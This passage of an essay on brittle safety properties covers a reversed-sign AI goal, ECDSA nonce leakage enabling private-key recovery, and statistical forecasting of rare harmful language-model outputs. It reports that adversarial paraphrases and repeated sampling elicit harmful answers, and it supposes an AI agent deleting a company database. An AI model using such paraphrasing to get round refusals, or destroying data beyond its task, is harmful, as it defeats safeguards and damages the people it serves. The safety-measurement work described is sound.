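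Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI with almost the right goal could do more harm than one whose goal has nothing to do with human values. In his most extreme example, an AI has a perfect measure, V, of everything people value, but an error reverses its sign. The AI then maximises −V and brings about the worst possible outcome. An AI that maximised only paperclips might ignore people's values, but this one would work against all of them, and it would do more harm the more accurately V described them.

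V and −V differ by a single symbol, but they would be as far apart as possible under the STARC distance from the previous section. In Tomasik's milder example, the difference in meaning is smaller. People ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe mental illness.

Errors like the reversed sign happen in ordinary life. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. The staff member who replied says he meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Hackers then gained access to Podesta's account, which a reply of gibberish would not have caused.

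Tomasik suggests that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as researchers get better at giving AI human values. The risk is close to zero if they don't try, and zero if they succeed perfectly. He gives a rough calculation for people whose main aim is to reduce suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI this aim can prevent at most that millionth, while reversing the aim by mistake could produce the full amount. On these figures, the attempt does more good than harm only if success is about a million times as likely as a reversal. A reversal is less of a concern for someone who wants to create happiness, because there is little happiness to lose compared with how much an AI could create.

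The main objection is that a complete reversal is very unlikely. Tomasik himself calls it a toy example and hopes that it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory can prevent random hardware faults from changing the sign, and separate teams can specify the goal independently and compare their results. If each of two teams has a one in a thousand chance of reversing the sign, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both do is one in a million. Unless the AI hides it, a completely reversed goal should also be obvious in early tests, because the AI would do badly at everything people wanted. A reversal that affected only rare situations would be much harder to notice.

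Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse overall. An AI whose only goal was making paperclips might run simulations full of suffering if they were useful, while one with nearly human values might avoid the worst kinds of cruelty. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, and the figure of one millionth is only an illustration. His argument therefore gives little reason to stop trying to align AI with human values, and more support to his proposal for research on avoiding near misses, including ways to design AI so that no small error could make it seek the outcomes people most want to avoid.

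## Safety properties that one violation defeats

A single reversed sign can ruin an AI's goal, and some other properties fail just as abruptly. They are brittle in the sense used in the first section, because arbitrarily small departures from them can cause large harm. This brittleness has four common causes: small leaks can add up to a whole secret, a rare failure can have a great many chances to occur, a brief lapse can do irreversible damage, and a small change can push a system over a threshold.

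### Secrets that leak a little at a time

A digital signature proves that a message or login comes from the holder of a private key, which is a large secret number. ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, also needs a new random secret number, called a nonce, for every signature. Aranha, Novaes and colleagues (2021), in *LadderLeak*, write the relation between the two as

k = z + h·x (modulo q)

Here k is the nonce, x is the private key, and z and h are public. One signature gives one equation with two unknowns, so it reveals neither. But if even two signatures among a billion use the same nonce, they give two equations with the same two unknowns, and x follows by simple algebra.

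Slightly predictable nonces have the same effect more slowly. PuTTY, a popular program for logging in to remote computers, made its nonces from a 512-bit hash, which was long enough for most keys. But one type of key needs 521-bit nonces, and Bäumer (2024) announced in *CVE-2024-31497* that the first nine bits of these were always zero. An attacker could recover the whole private key from about 60 signatures. By a rough count, 58 are enough, because each signature reveals nine bits and 58 × 9 is 522, just over the length of the key.

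A new version of PuTTY fixed the nonces but could not protect the old keys. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-31497*, the necessary signatures may already be public, because some programmers sign their work on open code-sharing sites. An attacker may therefore have enough signatures even if the user stops running the faulty version. Bäumer advised users to treat every affected key as compromised and revoke it.

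Even smaller leaks can be enough. According to the abstract of *LadderLeak* (IACR, 2020), most earlier attacks on ECDSA needed at least two bits of each nonce. Aranha and colleagues needed less than one, since their attack revealed only the first bit, and not every time. Hesse, Krahmer and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in LESS, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Knowing one bit of the randomness behind each signature is enough to recover the whole key from fewer than 1,200 signatures.

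These leaks are small only when counted in bits. Nine bits out of 521 is under 2%, but a truly random nonce starts with nine zeros only once in 512 times. The total variation distance between PuTTY's nonces and random ones was therefore 511/512, or 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. Even a single leaked bit rules out half of all nonces, which is a distance of 0.5.

Measuring how far nonces are from uniform by total variation distance also restores a proportional bound. If the nonces are independent and each is within δ of uniform, the deviation raises an attacker's chance of success over N signatures by at most Nδ. With a million signatures and a δ of 2⁻⁶⁴, the increase is at most about one in 18 trillion.

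Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced a strict general definition of secrecy, called non-interference, in 1982. A program satisfies it if changing the secret inputs never changes anything an outsider can observe. The definition excludes many useful programs. A cash machine that rejects a wrong PIN violates it, because an outsider learns from the rejection that the PIN is some other number.

Researchers therefore also measure how much a program leaks, but the average leak is a poor guide to harm. Suppose program A reveals an entire 64-bit key once in a thousand runs and nothing otherwise, while program B always reveals the first bit. A leaks 0.064 bits per run on average and B leaks 1 bit. But one run of A gives an attacker the key with probability 0.1%, whereas B doubles the chance of guessing it, from one in 2⁶⁴ to one in 2⁶³. In 2009 Geoffrey Smith proposed measuring the factor by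 which a leak multiplies the chance of guessing the secret in one try. That factor is 2 for B and about 18 million billion for A. A limit on this factor is a ratio bound, like the ones that protect against rare disasters under close distributions.

Cryptographers go further and require failure probabilities to be negligible, meaning that as keys get longer, the probability falls faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length. They require this because attackers can try repeatedly. If the number of attempts grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length, the attacker's overall chance of success is still negligible. With a failure probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ per attempt, an attacker has less than one chance in 10²⁰ of succeeding after 2⁶⁰ attempts. With a probability of one in a million, which would be excellent for most machines, the attacker would probably succeed within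 a few million attempts.

### Rare failures with many chances

If a system fails with probability p each time, independently of other uses, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure probability of one in a million, this gives:

| Uses | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
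| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The third row describes an example from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model gets a million requests a day. The model produces one harmful answer a day on average, though about 37% of days have none and 26% have two or more.

If each of n uses has probability p of failing, the chance of at least one failure is at most np. If the first failure does all the harm H, the expected harm is then at most npH. This bound is still proportional to p, but the constant L is now nH, which grows with the number of uses. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion uses below 1%, p has to be below about one in 100 billion. By the 3/ε rule, confirming that would take 300 billion tests without a failure.

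Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures from far fewer tests. A model that refuses a request may still have a small probability of complying, and this probability carries information even if the failure never occurs in testing. The method has four steps:

1. For each test request, measure the probability p that the model behaves badly.
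2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score among many more requests.

Suppose that one request in 100 has a p of at least e⁻²⁰, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least e⁻¹⁰. On the straight line, each further factor of ten in rarity then halves the exponent:

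| Share of requests | Their p is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8% |

A thousand tests of this model would probably show no failures, but 100,000 requests are forecast to include one that causes a failure about one time in twelve.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that assumes normally distributed scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. These results are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the largest deployments in the study were only a thousand times the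 size of the test set. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of that answer.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model will give any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample from it, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version produces harmful answers 30% of the time, and each is 1,000 times as likely as under the original, the estimate for the original is 0.03%. Ordinary testing needed 10 to 20 times as many samples. Such estimates matter because a model that refuses a request once may comply on another try. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. When asked 10,000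 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

A more serious weakness of the forecasts is that tests can miss rare kinds of input. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a dangerous prompt that makes up one in 100 million. A million tests would probably not include it, but ten billion uses would include it about a hundred times. A line fitted to tests without such prompts describes only ordinary prompts. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast of Jones and colleagues was too low for all eleven models the paper tested. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures fall on the line. In two artificial tasks, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and made the worst failures less likely. A gentler version reduced the error by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts.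 The training needs examples of the rare inputs, so it can't help with a kind of input that nobody has thought of.

A developer can estimate the rates of less rare failures before release by simulating deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took old ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2. For that model, the method was no better overall than assuming that rates would not change from the previous model, although it did better where rates had changed substantially. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, so nearly 30,000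 cases could occur in a billion conversations without reaching it. They leave rarer dangers to stress tests.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, so far only in very small models. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion, for example, could be broken into nine steps that each have a one in ten chance, given the step before. Their method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted more, as they should for a catastrophe. The most dangerous error is an estimate of zero, which some methods returned after finding no failures.

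These estimates all apply to inputs that arrive more or less at random, but an attacker may be able to search for inputs that cause failures. Angell and colleagues had another AI write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request. For one request, the most effective paraphrase raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. If only one user in a thousand happened to choose that wording, the average failure rate would be about 0.02%, but an attacker who had found it would succeed 19% of the time on a single try and 88% of the time within ten tries. The attacker could also publish the wording, and the average failure rate would rise as more people used it.

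When an adversary picks the inputs, the average failure rate no longer limits the harm. A better measure is how much work it takes to find a failure. The average rate indicates this only if searching for failures works no better than guessing. Cryptographers try to ensure this, but developers of language models cannot yet promise it. Strong optimisation has a similar effect even without an adversary, because it steers towards the outcomes where a goal is most wrong.

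### Lapses that nobody can undo

In some states, no action is safe. Suppose a chemical reaction heats a vessel by 0.1 degrees per minute for every degree above 100, and the cooler can remove at most 2 degrees per minute. At 110 degrees the reaction adds 1 degree per minute, so the cooler can bring the temperature back down. Above 120 degrees the reaction adds more than the cooler can remove, so the temperature keeps rising whatever the operators do.

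If the cooler stops when the vessel is at 110 degrees, the temperature passes 120 after about 6.93 minutes. If the cooler restarts at full power after 6.9 minutes, the vessel slowly cools and no harm follows. If it restarts after 7 minutes, the vessel is at 120.1 degrees and keeps getting hotter, slowly at first and then faster. A seven-minute lapse therefore ends the same way as a permanent one, even though the cooler would have been available for 99.9987% of that year.

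The share of time is a poor measure of distance here because it counts every minute equally. The distance to the point of no return is a better one. At 110 degrees, it is 10 degrees, or 6.9 minutes without cooling. It shrinks while operators can still act and reaches zero before the disaster. Shields apply the same idea by intervening before the last safe action is gone.

Harm can increase gradually even after a point of no return. The car in the first section had to start braking 40 metres from an obstacle. If its brakes slow it at a constant rate from 100 km/h, it hits the obstacle at about 16 km/h when braking starts at 39 metres, and at 50 km/h when braking starts at 30 metres. A collision is unavoidable in both cases, but its energy is proportional to the number of metres by which the driver was late, so the harm is still roughly gradual. In the vessel, harm jumps at 120 degrees because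 every path beyond that point leads to the same explosion.

Regulators set stricter rules where later action cannot limit the damage. The International Atomic Energy Agency distinguishes two kinds of radioactive release from a power plant. An "early" release happens too soon for evacuation and other measures outside the plant to be fully effective. A "large" release is too big to handle with measures limited in time and area. Designers have to "practically eliminate" both, which means making them physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. The requirements for ordinary accidents are weaker because there is time to respond.

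### Thresholds and margins

Nuclear engineers call this sudden jump a cliff-edge effect. The IAEA glossary (2022) defines it as severely abnormal plant behaviour that occurs when a small deviation in one parameter causes an abrupt change from one condition to another, and thus "a sudden large variation in plant conditions".

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 is the best-known case. According to Power Magazine, the plant's original design assumed a tsunami of at most 3.1 metres. The main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea, and a wave lower than that would have left the emergency generators dry. The tsunami reached about 15 metres, entered the buildings, and flooded most of the generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

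IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* now requires two margins. Equipment important to safety must have an adequate margin against the external hazards the plant is designed for, so that a slightly worse flood or earthquake does not cause a cliff edge effect, an abrupt change to severely abnormal conditions. The equipment that provides the last protection against an early or large radioactive release must also have a margin against natural hazards more severe than those the plant is designed for. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists both kinds of margin among the lessons of Fukushima.

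A margin does more than make an accident less likely. Suppose a tank bursts at 12 bar and the damage is $10 million. If the specification allows any pressure below 12 bar, the tiniest violation can cost $10 million, and no proportional bound holds. If the specification sets the limit at 10 bar, violations of less than 2 bar do no harm, and larger ones cost at most $10 million. So for every violation d,

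harm ≤ (H/m) · d

where m is the margin. Here L is $5 million per bar, and doubling the margin would halve it. The cliff is still there, but it is now at a known distance from the specification.

A safety margin works only if engineers know roughly where the point of failure is and how far conditions may vary. At Fukushima, for example, adding one metre to the original design tsunami height of 3.1 metres would have made no difference.

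### Designs that make loss gradual

These margins support a general objection to the idea of brittle properties. Perhaps no property is brittle in itself, and properties only ever seem brittle because of a bad measure or a bad design. Engineers can add margins, redundancy, rate limits or ways to recover, so that a small violation does little harm.

For thresholds, the objection is largely right, as the tank shows. Redundancy can help too. If a plant needs one working pump and has three, each with a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million if the failures are independent. But if there is also a 0.1% chance of a flood that disables every pump, the total risk is about one in a thousand, and a fourth pump in the same basement would hardly reduce it. Because a small error about independence can undo most of the benefit of redundancy, the IAEA's design rules require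 designers to consider common causes of failure and, where necessary, to use physical separation and different types of equipment.

Repetition also becomes manageable if someone can limit it. A thief who may try three PINs on a stolen bank card has a 0.03% chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN, while a thief with unlimited tries is certain to guess it. But the limit has to cover every route, because a gang with a million stolen cards can try three PINs on each and expect to open about 300 accounts. The developer of a language model can limit requests and repair the model after the first failure, which keeps one failure from becoming thousands. This helps little if the first failure does the serious harm.

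Secrecy is harder, but design still helps. If PuTTY's users had replaced their keys after every 20 signatures, each key would have leaked about 180 of its 521 bits, which by the rough count above is too few to recover it. A key can also be split among five computers so that any three can use it but any two together hold no information about it. If each computer has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others, the chance that thieves get the key in a given year is about one in 100,000. But a shared software flaw could again expose all five at once. Replacing a key protects only what happens afterwards, so someone who has already copied and decrypted a patient's medical records can still keep them.

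The objection is weakest for irreversible harm, though people can often make an act reversible. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's database, which would cost $50 million to rebuild. With hourly backups, the company loses at most an hour's work, perhaps $10,000, and the loss is proportional to the time since the last backup. The backups have to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, or the same mistake will delete them too. A rule that deletions take effect only after 24 hours would give people time to notice.

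A death, the extinction of a species or the release of a secret to everyone cannot be undone. A designer can add margins and independent barriers to help prevent such a loss, but nothing done afterwards makes it smaller. The only proportional bound left is on expected harm, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. If the loss is large enough, keeping expected harm acceptably low requires a probability far below anything that ordinary testing can confirm.
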